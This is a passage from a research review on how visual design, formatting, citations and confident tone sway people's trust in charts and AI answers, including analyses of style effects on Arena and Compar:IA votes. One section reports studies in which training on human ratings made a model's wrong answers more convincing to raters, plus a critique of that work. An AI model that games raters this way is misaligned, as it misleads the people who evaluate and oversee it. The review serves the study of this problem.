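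After participants learned which headlines were false, their belief in those headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and the qualities of the picture no longer predicted belief. Whitehead and colleagues likewise found that pictures matter little compared with a clear statement of the truth.

Guo and colleagues also asked 150 other people to judge the headlines without rating the pictures first. This group believed false headlines slightly more, at 4.41, and true ones about the same, at 4.78 compared with 4.81 in the group that rated the pictures. The gap between true and false headlines was 0.37 points in this group and 0.67 among people who had first rated how realistic and informative the pictures were. Examining the pictures may have helped people tell true headlines from false ones without making them more suspicious in general. This result is tentative because the difference for false headlines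 only just reached significance and came from comparing two separate experiments.

### Beautiful graphs

Chujun Lin and Mark Thornton collected 310 graphs from scientific publications, 110 from news reports and 439 from social media, and asked people how beautiful each graph looked and how much they trusted it. In all three collections, people put more trust in graphs they found more beautiful, according to *Beautiful Graphs Increase Trust*, a Notes on Persuasion newsletter article that quotes their paper at length. Graphs in vibrant colours scored highest for beauty, and those in black, white and red scored lowest.

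A correlation like this could arise because careful researchers make graphs that are both more beautiful and more reliable. Lin and Thornton therefore also drew the same data in more and less beautiful ways. People trusted the more beautiful version more and thought its maker more competent. After Lin and Thornton adjusted for perceived competence, beauty had no significant remaining effect on trust, as one would expect if people treat good design as a sign of expertise. The adjustment is weaker evidence than the redrawn graphs, however, because ratings of competence and trustworthiness might both reflect a single good impression, as in the halo effect.

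Lin and Thornton also studied graphs outside the laboratory. Beautiful graphs drew more comments on Reddit, and scientific papers with more beautiful graphs had more citations, but there was no such pattern for news. The citation result is hard to interpret because a well-funded team may be able to afford both a designer and a better study.

### Decoration, fonts and colour

Song, Cho and colleagues found in *Visualizing Trust* that people trusted charts with most kinds of decoration less than plain ones. They took eight published infographics on subjects such as Olympic medals, COVID-19 and carbon emissions, and made a plain bar chart from the data in each. Four infographics had a cartoon style, with hand-drawn bars and lettering. The other four had an image style, with pictures of real objects as the bars.

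In the first experiment, 148 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a chart's message was credible. Plain charts averaged 5.04 and decorated ones 4.34. Nearly all of the difference came from decorated charts that used cartoons, which averaged 3.76, while image-style charts averaged 4.88. When participants had to choose the more credible of two versions, they strongly favoured plain charts over cartoons, with an odds ratio of about 15, but had no significant preference between plain and image-style charts. The results were similar when Song and colleagues asked which chart people would use in a professional presentation.

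Song and colleagues let some participants answer "neither" when choosing between two charts. These participants still preferred plain charts to cartoons, but less strongly, because some considered the two equally credible. If raters of AI answers cannot record a tie, their choices will not show when they consider two answers equally credible.

In the second experiment, 160 people ranked six versions of a chart from least to most credible for each of four topics. Song and colleagues then compared matched pairs of versions that differed in a single feature. Colour raised a chart by about one place in the ranking. Hand-drawn lettering lowered a chart the most, by about 2.75 places, and cartoon bars lowered it by about one place.

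The abstract of *Visualizing Trust* lists bars made from pictures of real objects among the features that raised credibility, but the caption to the paper's opening figure says they lowered it. The analysis of Experiment 2C, which compared bar styles, supports the caption. With colour and font held constant, people ranked plain bars as significantly more credible than image bars, and the pattern held for most topics.

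Song and colleagues had predicted that grey charts would seem more credible, but people in the second experiment preferred colour when nothing else changed. Several people in the first experiment had complained that bright colours were distracting or unprofessional. The two experiments used different people and different charts, so the findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be careful with raters' own explanations of what they find convincing.

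Some of those explanations fit the idea that people take visuals as signs of effort. One participant said of an image-style chart that "it seems like more effort was put into this chart", and thought it more credible for that reason. Another assumed that somebody had paid to have it made. A few people mentioned the effort behind the cartoons, although participants found cartoons the least credible style overall.

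Song and colleagues attribute the success of plain charts to familiarity. After decades of default settings in office software, people associate ordinary fonts and simple bars with scientific detachment. An AI system that draws its charts with standard plotting software produces this look automatically, whether its numbers are right or wrong. So the design that people find most credible is also one of the easiest to produce. However, 22 of the 160 people ranked plain charts as the least credible.

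Making a page more elaborate may also increase its appeal more than its credibility. Song and colleagues cite earlier research in which static charts made news articles more credible, while interactive charts made them more engaging but had no significant effect on credibility.

### Guesses about who made the chart

Lin and Thornton's beautiful graphs and Song and colleagues' plain ones can both look like the work of a competent professional, but cartoons usually don't. Amy Rae Fox, Michelle Morgenstern, Graham Jones and colleagues studied such impressions in the surveys described in MIT's *Charts can be social artifacts that communicate more than just data*, which asked people who they thought had made a chart and why. People took one chart for "an infographic on Fox News" when its message was hidden, but once they could read the message, they decided the chart came from Democrats trying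 to reach conservatives. People with good data skills also made such guesses.

Holistic News' *Your Brain Believes the Look, Not the Data* reports that some people suspected very beautiful charts of being advertisements. One respondent said of their makers that "they are trying to sell you something". Charts that looked like the default output of a word processor seemed amateurish but honest. By Holistic News' figures, beauty accounted for 13% of the variation in trust, and beliefs about the maker's intentions accounted for 38%. That 13% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, which is far from negligible but leaves most of the variation to other causes.

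Raters who compare two AI answers usually know that AI produced both, so they have less reason to wonder whether marketers were involved. They can still judge which system is more capable, and if they do so partly by the look of the charts, Lin and Thornton's finding about competence would apply.

### Clarity and detail

How attractive a chart is doesn't determine how easy it is to read. *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* (2022) reports experiments in which the researchers camouflaged scatterplots to make them harder to process. People trusted the camouflaged versions less. This is direct evidence that ease of reading raises trust. It is also a problem for using ratings to measure accuracy, because the data behind a clear scatterplot are no better than those behind a camouflaged one.

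The relationship is less consistent for other charts. *Vistrust* (2023), which included bar and line charts at three levels of complexity, found that people who found a chart clearer trusted it more. They also trusted line charts less as the charts became more complex, but complexity did not reduce trust in bar charts. People's general trust in science had the strongest influence on their trust in the charts. Tal similarly found that charts had more effect on students who believed in science.

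*Insufficient Information To Assess Trustworthiness* found that simplifying a chart can also lower trust. It showed 162 people the same scientific result as a bar chart of group averages and as a sina plot, which shows every individual observation as a point. People rated the bar chart as less trustworthy. Their reaction is reasonable, because a bar chart of averages hides whether nearly everyone in a group was close to the average or a few extreme cases produced it, and the points let a reader check. Unlike a change of font, adding the points gives the reader more evidence. However, an AI system could invent the points too, and the added detail would then be additional false claims.

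### Trust in a chart and belief in a claim

The table lists the visual features that these experiments tested, with the question that people answered in each case.

| Visual feature | Effect | What people judged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart repeating the text | Raised belief at first, but not in four replications | Whether a drug works | The Jury Expert; Dragicevic and Jansen |
| Accurate line graph | Reduced false beliefs | Factual questions with known answers | Nyhan and Reifler |
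| Related picture that proves nothing | Raised belief in uncertain claims, but had no effect beside corrections | Whether a claim is true | Whitehead and colleagues |
| Realistic AI image that seems to give evidence | Went with more belief in false headlines | Belief in a headline | Guo and colleagues |
| Beauty | Raised trust | Trust in a graph | Notes on Persuasion |
| Colour | Raised credibility | Credibility of a chart's message | Song and colleagues |
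| Hand-drawn lettering, cartoon bars, image bars | Lowered credibility | Credibility of a chart's message | Song and colleagues |
| Camouflaged points | Lowered trust | Trust in a scatterplot | *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations* |
| Individual observations in place of averages | Raised trustworthiness | Trustworthiness of a chart | *Insufficient Information To Assess Trustworthiness* |

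The first four rows concern what people believed about the world. The other five concern how much they trusted a chart or found it credible, and the effects of design are most consistent in this group. Trust and belief are related, but someone can find a chart trustworthy without having decided whether its message is true.

In *A Four-Stage Framework of Visual Complexity and Trust as Mediated by Effort*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured people's trust in a chart's visual design separately from their trust in its data. As charts became more complex, trust in the design fell, rose, fell again and rose again, while trust in the data stayed stable. If this is true of design in general, a rater could admire the look of the savings page without trusting its figures any more. But complexity is only one aspect of design, and Lin and Thornton's redrawn graphs suggest that beauty may affect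 trust in the data.

Among the experiments that measured belief, those on truthiness come closest to testing overrating, because participants judge whether a claim is true and only the picture changes. But each claim is a single sentence with no supporting reasons, whereas an AI answer normally gives reasons. Whitehead and colleagues' results suggest that a picture matters less when the text gives readers information they can use to judge the claim. However, the text in their experiments gave the right answer, while a wrong AI answer gives reasons for a wrong one. Readers who cannot fault those reasons may have no better basis for judging the answer than how the page looks.

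## Experiments in which people judge AI output

In the experiment closest to this situation, people judged an AI system's predictions without seeing how it made them. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which most need to pass to practise in the United States. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The model is right 93.7% of the time because most candidates in its data passed, but predicting a pass for everyone would be right more often, 94.8% of the time.

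Each of the 83 participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background, including the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model. A second group of 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus histograms of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar past candidates. All the added information was accurate, but none of it revealed the rule.

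People who saw the fullest version agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more, scoring 25.3 on the study's trust scale, compared with 16.8 for people who saw the basic version. On the paper's measure of over-reliance, people followed the model in 89.3% of errors with the fullest version and 75.3% with the others. It is unclear from the paper's wording whether these errors were the model's or the participants' own. The figures are the share of wrong predictions that people accepted only if the errors were the model's.

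The results on fairness are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People who saw the basic version rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7, while both other groups rated it at 4.8. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly on gender, overall bias or ethics. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the basic version mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

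This is good evidence that irrelevant detail can make a bad model more persuasive, but it isn't a test of visual polish. Correll and colleagues varied how much information people saw and left the effect of beauty to future work. The versions also differed in substance, because the histograms and profiles added claims, some of which may have been useful. The profiles showed similar candidates' real exam results, most of which were probably passes, since about 95% of candidates in the data passed. That is a fair reason to expect another pass, which the model predicted for everyone except Black men.

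The experiment also had no sound model for comparison, so it can't show whether the extra material changed people's acceptance threshold or their discrimination.

### Designed pages and chat text

There is more evidence on whether people like designed answers. Leviathan and colleagues compared web pages made by Google's system with a language model's usual reply, which is text with headings, bold type and lists. They used two sets of about 100 prompts, one sampled from a public comparison site and one they wrote themselves. Two raters judged each result, so each percentage is based on roughly 200 judgments. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* made a similar comparison with 100 queries written by an AI model, and took the majority view of three annotators. In a further test, 76 people each supplied five of their own typical queries.

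| Comparison | Preferred the designed page | Preferred the chat text | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leviathan and colleagues, prompts from a public site | 82.8% | 13.9% | 3.3% |
| Leviathan and colleagues, prompts written for the study | 90.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, against Claude 3.7 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, against GPT-4o | 69% | 30% | 1% |
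| *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, people's own queries | 50.8% | 41.1% | 8.2% |

Leviathan and colleagues asked their raters only for a preference, on a three-point scale. They also counted "output errors", which fell from 60% with an old model to 0% with the newest on one prompt set, but these appear to be technical failures in making a page, not false statements. Correctness would be hard to define for many of the prompts, such as "green things" and "Cute monster gallery" from the researchers' own set. That set also includes "is 897 prime?", which has a right answer (no, because 897 is 3 times 299), but a preference doesn't show whether the rater noticed any wrong answer.

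The pages and the text could also differ in content. Instructions from an early prototype of Google's system require the model to search the web before stating facts about people, places or events, and to support every factual claim with the search results. Leviathan and colleagues describe the chat text only as standard model output. If the model wrote it without such searches, some raters may have preferred the pages because they were more accurate or up to date. The pages also had maps, simulations and games that the text could not offer. The 90.5% preference could therefore come from raters overrating wrong pages, correctly choosing better ones, or both.

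Another comparison in the same study comes closer to isolating the effect of presentation. Raters preferred formatted text to unformatted text in 81.1% of comparisons on one prompt set and 84.0% on the other. This preference was nearly as strong as the one for a whole designed page over formatted text. The paper doesn't state whether the formatted and unformatted versions had the same words. If they did, the preference was for headings, bold type and lists alone.

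Annotators for *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* compared designed pages with text answers overall and on seven qualities, but not on accuracy. The pages had their largest lead on looks, where annotators preferred them to GPT-4o's text by 80% to 13%. On how well the answer met the request, the lead was 57% to 32%. The pages' wider margin over Claude 3.7 may be partly artificial. About a quarter of Claude's replies included a separate document or program, and the researchers removed these to keep the comparison to text, which probably left some answers incomplete.

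The advantage nearly disappeared when people judged answers to their own questions. These questions were more varied and often personal, so a designed page may have been less useful for them. People also know better what they need from an answer to their own question, so appearance may influence their judgment less. The study can't separate these explanations, but the result gives reason to doubt that the margins seen with prepared prompts would hold in ordinary use.

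Some annotators' comments connect looks with credibility. In comments that mentioned credibility or professionalism, people favoured the designed page 86.5% of the time, with remarks such as "GenUI is more professionally written". Many of them acknowledged that both versions answered the question reasonably well. These comments made up only 3.3% of the total, but people are often unaware of what sways them, as Nisbett and Wilson found with the lecturer's accent, so the small share is weak evidence that credibility played little part. The paper's ethics section includes a warning that a polished presentation may make people overconfident in answers that contain false information, but none of the paper's experiments tests this.

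### Judging whether an answer is right

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, directly measured how correct 5,151 American AI users thought a chatbot's answers were. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong answers advised watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high. Most screenshots also had some sign of reliability, such as a confidence label or source icons.

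People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a correct answer would be higher than one of a wrong answer only about 55% of the time. Each topic had only one wrong answer, so other mistakes might be easier or harder to spot. Still, a reader could check the physics error with a line of arithmetic.

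Warren and colleagues labeled chatbot answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether the answers were right. Among people who saw the labels, correct answers had an average rating of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers labeled high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those labeled low confidence 3.62, so the label changed ratings as much as correctness did. The label's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, as one would expect if it made people more or less willing to accept any answer without changing how well they could tell right from wrong.

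A confidence label is a claim about the answer, so this is still not an effect of polish. The experiment also varied presentation more directly, showing the high or low rating to some people as a small label under the answer and to others in a more prominent chat bubble. The bubble did not make answers seem more accurate, and it slightly worsened people's overall impression of the chatbot, by 0.13 standard deviations. The bubble tested conspicuousness rather than attractiveness, but the result counts against the idea that any extra visual emphasis increases trust.

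Warren and colleagues then told everyone whether the answer had been right. Trust in correct and wrong answers now differed by 1.9 standard deviations, and the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect. The fake photographs in Guo and colleagues' experiment also stopped having an effect once people knew the truth.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether answers were correct, and their results show that helpfulness ratings can be a poor substitute for that judgment. They tested the model's reasoning trace, the long working it writes before answering, as well as explanations for and against an answer. People who saw the trace accepted 75.0% of correct answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.57, compared with 0.16 for those who saw only the answer. The groups were small, so these estimates are rough.

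Participants nevertheless called the trace helpful only 56.5% of the time, the lowest score of any explanation. They gave the highest score, 83.0%, to the one-sided argument for the answer, which had a lower d′ of 0.44. A developer who kept the explanations people found most helpful would therefore not have kept the ones that best helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. This difference doesn't show that feeling helped causes mistakes, since some people may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

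### Links, citations and coloured text

References are among the most common additions to AI answers, and researchers have tested their effect by adding them without changing the text. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI search summaries for nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. Reference links raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it. Broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones.

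A reference implies that a source supports the answer, so an invented link adds a falsehood as well as making the answer look scholarly. But readers responded to good and bad links alike, so most were probably reacting to the presence of links rather than to what the links led to. Li and Aral did not vary whether the answers were right, so the extra trust was not necessarily a mistake.

They also tested coloured highlighting, with green for high-confidence passages and orange for low-confidence ones. Both colours lowered trust, so visual additions to AI answers can reduce trust as well as raise it. A patch of colour in the middle of a paragraph may make readers wonder what is wrong with that passage.

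Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got a similar result in a live question-answering test where each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but checking was optional, so those who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with.

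### Confident and friendly wording

The best-known early evidence that style can hide errors in AI answers concerns tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in AI-written text and another to rate its overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single score of the kind developers often use in training was only a weak indicator of factual accuracy.

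The crowdworkers also struggled to judge facts separately from an answer's other qualities, which looks like a halo effect. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

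In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers judged the answers, and the researchers also checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

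The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims, so these were not matched pairs. The researchers also used their own judgments as the standard of truth, which they admit is not strictly unbiased. The study is still useful because it compares perceived errors with an estimate of real ones. A correlation alone, such as the 0.68 it found between assertiveness and rated quality, could arise because better answers are also more confident.

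Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) controlled correctness more tightly in a later experiment, reported in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong, and randomised which questions got wrong answers. Some people used a chatbot with a warm manner and others used a neutral one. Everyone could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's.

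Yazan and colleagues found that whether participants checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Some checked regardless of the answer, and others trusted the chatbot by default. Web access did not eliminate over-reliance. Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who ran ordinary web searches were not. Permission to look up facts therefore won't protect paid raters from being swayed by style if many never use it.

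### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Hosking and colleagues suspected that training on human ratings would make models more assertive, but their only evidence was a loose comparison between different models. Wen and colleagues compared the same model before and after training. Besides the version trained with Chatbot Arena votes, they tested one trained with a reward model built for the reading task. With that version, raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

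In the programming task, wrong answers became more convincing as they became harder to read. The trained model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate parts. Raters couldn't follow the logic, so they relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the wrong programs often passed. The untrained model's wrong programs were tidier, and raters could find the faulty part more easily. Clear presentation can therefore help people reject a wrong answer. If the same holds for charts, a plain, readable chart of bad numbers might do less harm than a dense paragraph with the same mistake.

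Later work has weakened the claim that ordinary training causes this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported serious problems. The reading task used stories of about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), but training cut each to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

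Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had barely changed in the original. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, it learned little beyond guessing, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement. They did not repeat the other two versions or the tests with human raters. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design, because real raters often cannot read everything.

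The critique does not change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But that finding is better evidence about a narrower case, in which neither the model nor the reward model has what it needs to be right, so training can raise the score only by making answers look better. An AI system would be in much the same position if it had to draw a chart without the underlying figures, for a reward model that could not check them.

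### Visual polish and correctness together

A limited search found no experiment that varied both the visual polish and the correctness of AI answers, although one may exist. Experiments by Warren et al. and Yazan et al. come close, but they varied labels and tone instead of charts and layout. The studies of designed pages included polished visuals but did not measure correctness.

*May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?* (2026), a study of AI-made visuals, reports experts' views on which cosmetic changes, such as smoothing or new lighting, are acceptable in a visualisation. These views don't show what readers will believe. The paper also cites research in which people found identical work less credible when they thought AI had made it. Trust ratings from experiments on human-made charts may therefore be too high for AI answers, even if the difference between plain and polished versions is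 similar.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied beginners making charts with ChatGPT. In 26 of 60 sessions, at least one chart was hard or impossible to use, or the participant wrote down a false conclusion. Of the 178 charts, 70 lacked units and 50 had a shortened axis, which can make a small difference look large. ChatGPT misinterpreted 33 of the charts. Some of the faults also made the charts look bad, so for these users an ugly chart may have been a reasonable warning sign. That sign would become less useful if newer systems improved the look of their charts faster than the accuracy.

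Without the missing experiment, nobody can say whether polish makes people accept more wrong answers, or how many more. A well-designed page might raise ratings of right and wrong answers alike, as Warren and colleagues' confidence labels did, or make mistakes easier to find, as the tidy programs did in Wen and colleagues' study. The effect could differ between a decorative image and a readable chart, and between raters who see one answer and raters who compare two. Any effect would probably be largest for people who cannot check the answer themselves. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged 80.0% of bare answers correctly, while those who said they did not know how judged 46.7% correctly, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

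## Votes on public AI comparison sites

The experiments described so far involved a few thousand people at most, and the researchers usually chose the questions. Public comparison sites have collected hundreds of thousands of votes from people asking whatever they like. The best known is Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two AI models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast while the names are showing don't count towards the rankings.

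To rank models from votes, the site fits the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, but gives each AI model one score for all its answers. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and B wins 60% of its votes against model C. The formula then places A as far above B as B is above C and predicts that A would win about 69% of votes against C, even if voters never compared the two. Arena lists a model once it has 1,000 votes, as Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* explains, and weights the votes so that models it shows more often gain no advantage.

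Nobody checks whether the winning answer was correct, so these rankings measure preference. They can still influence what developers build. Arena shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. In April 2025, LMArena announced that a version of Meta's Llama 4 on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. Optimising for preference can mean giving better answers as well as more attractive ones, and readers can't distinguish the two from the ranking alone.

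### Adding presentation to the formula

Style control is an attempt to separate them. To the gap between the models' scores, $s_A - s_B$, it adds the visible differences between the two answers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

For each feature $f$, such as the number of bold phrases, $\Delta_f$ measures how much A's answer exceeds B's, and the coefficient $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The fit estimates the scores and coefficients together, and the site then ranks the models by score alone. The adjusted ranking therefore predicts how the models would compare if their answers had equal amounts of every measured feature.

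The effect of a coefficient is easiest to see in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. With one feature, the formula becomes

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\,s_A - s_B} \times e^{\,\gamma \Delta}$$

so a difference of one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.174, the odds rise by 19%. In an even contest they go from 1 to 1.19, and A's chance of winning goes from 50% to 1.19/2.19, or 54.3%. In a contest that A would win 90% of the time anyway, the same difference adds only about 1.5 points.

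The adjustment reverses this calculation. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 1.5. If A also typically uses one unit more bold text, dividing by 1.19 gives adjusted odds of 1.26, or a win rate of about 56%. The method attributes the other four percentage points to bold text.

This correction is fair only if $\gamma$ measures the effect of bold text itself on votes. Because every model has its own score, $\gamma$ is estimated mostly from answers in which a model uses more or less bold than usual. Those answers may also differ in other ways. For example, a model that refuses a request often writes only a sentence or two with no formatting. A voter who rejects the refusal has a good reason unrelated to formatting, but the vote still counts as evidence that formatting attracts votes.

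### LMArena's use of style control

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the adjustment in August 2024. The post announcing it, *Does style matter?* (2024), opens by asking why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS controlled for answer length and for headings, lists and bold text, which chatbots produce with a simple markup called Markdown. It measured each feature as a share of the two answers' total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

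When LMSYS controlled for length, lists, headings and bold text, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056, because formatted answers tend to be long and the formatting coefficients then included some of the effect of length.

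LMSYS warned that length could also correlate with quality. A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is more likely to be right, so penalising length could also penalise good reasoning. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to settle such questions.

LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, kept the method and later extended it. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone to the controls. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the site's rankings, includes the style adjustment. The company has also released its full ranking history, with and without style control, for text, vision, search and document questions. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site made the unadjusted search ranking the default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. This implies that the adjusted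 ranking was the usual default elsewhere.

Arena has since used the same approach for other biases. In May 2026 it added terms for two biases it had noticed in a new kind of vote, in which the site turns an ordinary chat into a comparison. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that had answered earlier in the conversation.

These corrections change the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the original votes would still learn any preference for formatting they contain. LMArena (2025) published 140,000 conversations with votes and found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. The release includes Markdown counts and length, so developers who train on it could make a similar adjustment.

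Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another comparison site with style control. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI also controlled for loading time and found that people preferred answers that took longer to appear. The company suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, although something else about slow answers could explain the preference. If Scale AI is right, people treat a longer wait as a sign of effort, as they might an elaborate chart.

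### Formatting in 137,113 French votes

The most detailed analysis of formatting uses votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses the site's French-language votes, excluding ties. Its main formatting analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models. Because people sometimes kept chatting after they voted, the researchers reconstructed the text each voter had seen when voting.

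The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose with each standard deviation of difference in a feature between the two answers. The first column of figures covers each feature alone, the second covers the five formatting features together, and the third adds length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. All three control for which model wrote each answer.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
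|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

Most of the figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with headings is usually longer and also has bold text and lists, so the figure for one feature considered alone includes some of the effect of the others. The last column uses only 127,092 votes because some answers lacked the language measurements. On those same votes, the figure for bold text was +20.4% before length and language were included, so the fall to +11.0% is not due to the smaller sample. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, +11.0% corresponds to winning 52.6% of the time.

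Among the language features, varied vocabulary had the strongest link to winning, with 16.8% higher odds. Longer answers had 8.3% higher odds. Voters have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so votes don't depend only on what is visible at a glance. LMSYS had found that length mattered far more than bold text, but the two studies measured the features differently, and LMSYS did not include vocabulary. In the French data, length also had the largest coefficient until the researchers added the language features that overlap with it.

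A difference of a few percentage points can still move a model many ranks when many models have similar scores. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points means tenfold odds of winning, a 19% rise in the odds is worth 30 points. Adjusting for formatting alone left the ranking much the same overall, but Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. After adjusting for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten ranks.

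Compar:IA's public ranking adjusts for length and formatting by default. In the 27 July 2026 ranking, this adjustment raised GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and lowered Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. A visitor who expects GPT-5.3 to lead may find the adjusted list more believable, but as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, that expectation is weak support for the list because it comes from outside the data.

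Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. About 89% of votes came after a single question and answer. In these, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with 7.4% in conversations with two or more questions. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, this corresponds to winning 56.5% and 51.8% of the time. After controlling for length and language, the increases in odds were 15.8% and 3.1%. The increase linked to more varied vocabulary fell only slightly in longer conversations, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

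Bold text may influence voters more when they have little else to go on. After several turns, they have also seen how each model handles follow-up questions and corrections. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read more carefully. The researchers also counted formatting across all the turns a voter had seen, so the same difference in bold phrases is spread over more text in a long conversation. This may explain part of the result but not all of it, since the figure for lists hardly changed.

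### Bias or better answers

The French results could mean that formatting sways voters regardless of an answer's content, or that better answers tend to be better organised. If the second explanation is right, style control removes some of the quality that a ranking should measure.

The best evidence for bias is that bold text was still associated with winning after the researchers accounted for the model and the answer's length and vocabulary. The association was also strongest where voters had seen least of the models. Scale AI found a similar pattern among models whose developers deliver their answers as plain text. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often arrived on its site without Markdown and tended to rank lower. The missing formatting came from how the developer's system returned the text, so it is little evidence of how well the model reasons. Adjusting for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th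 place to 5th, but the full adjustment put it back in 9th, so this pattern is suggestive at most.

However, formatting can also be useful. Bold text helps a reader find the main point, and a numbered list separates the steps of a recipe. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they had learned. It is reasonable to prefer an answer that is easier to use.

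The pattern across tasks partly fits this view. Bold text went with winning in explanations, summaries and advice, but not in translations, where emphasis has little purpose. Code blocks helped in programming answers but hurt in prose answers. Voters who simply liked visible formatting should have rewarded it in every task. This evidence is rough, because the researchers sorted questions by keywords without checking the results, and the translation group was small enough that its figure of −11.8% could be chance.

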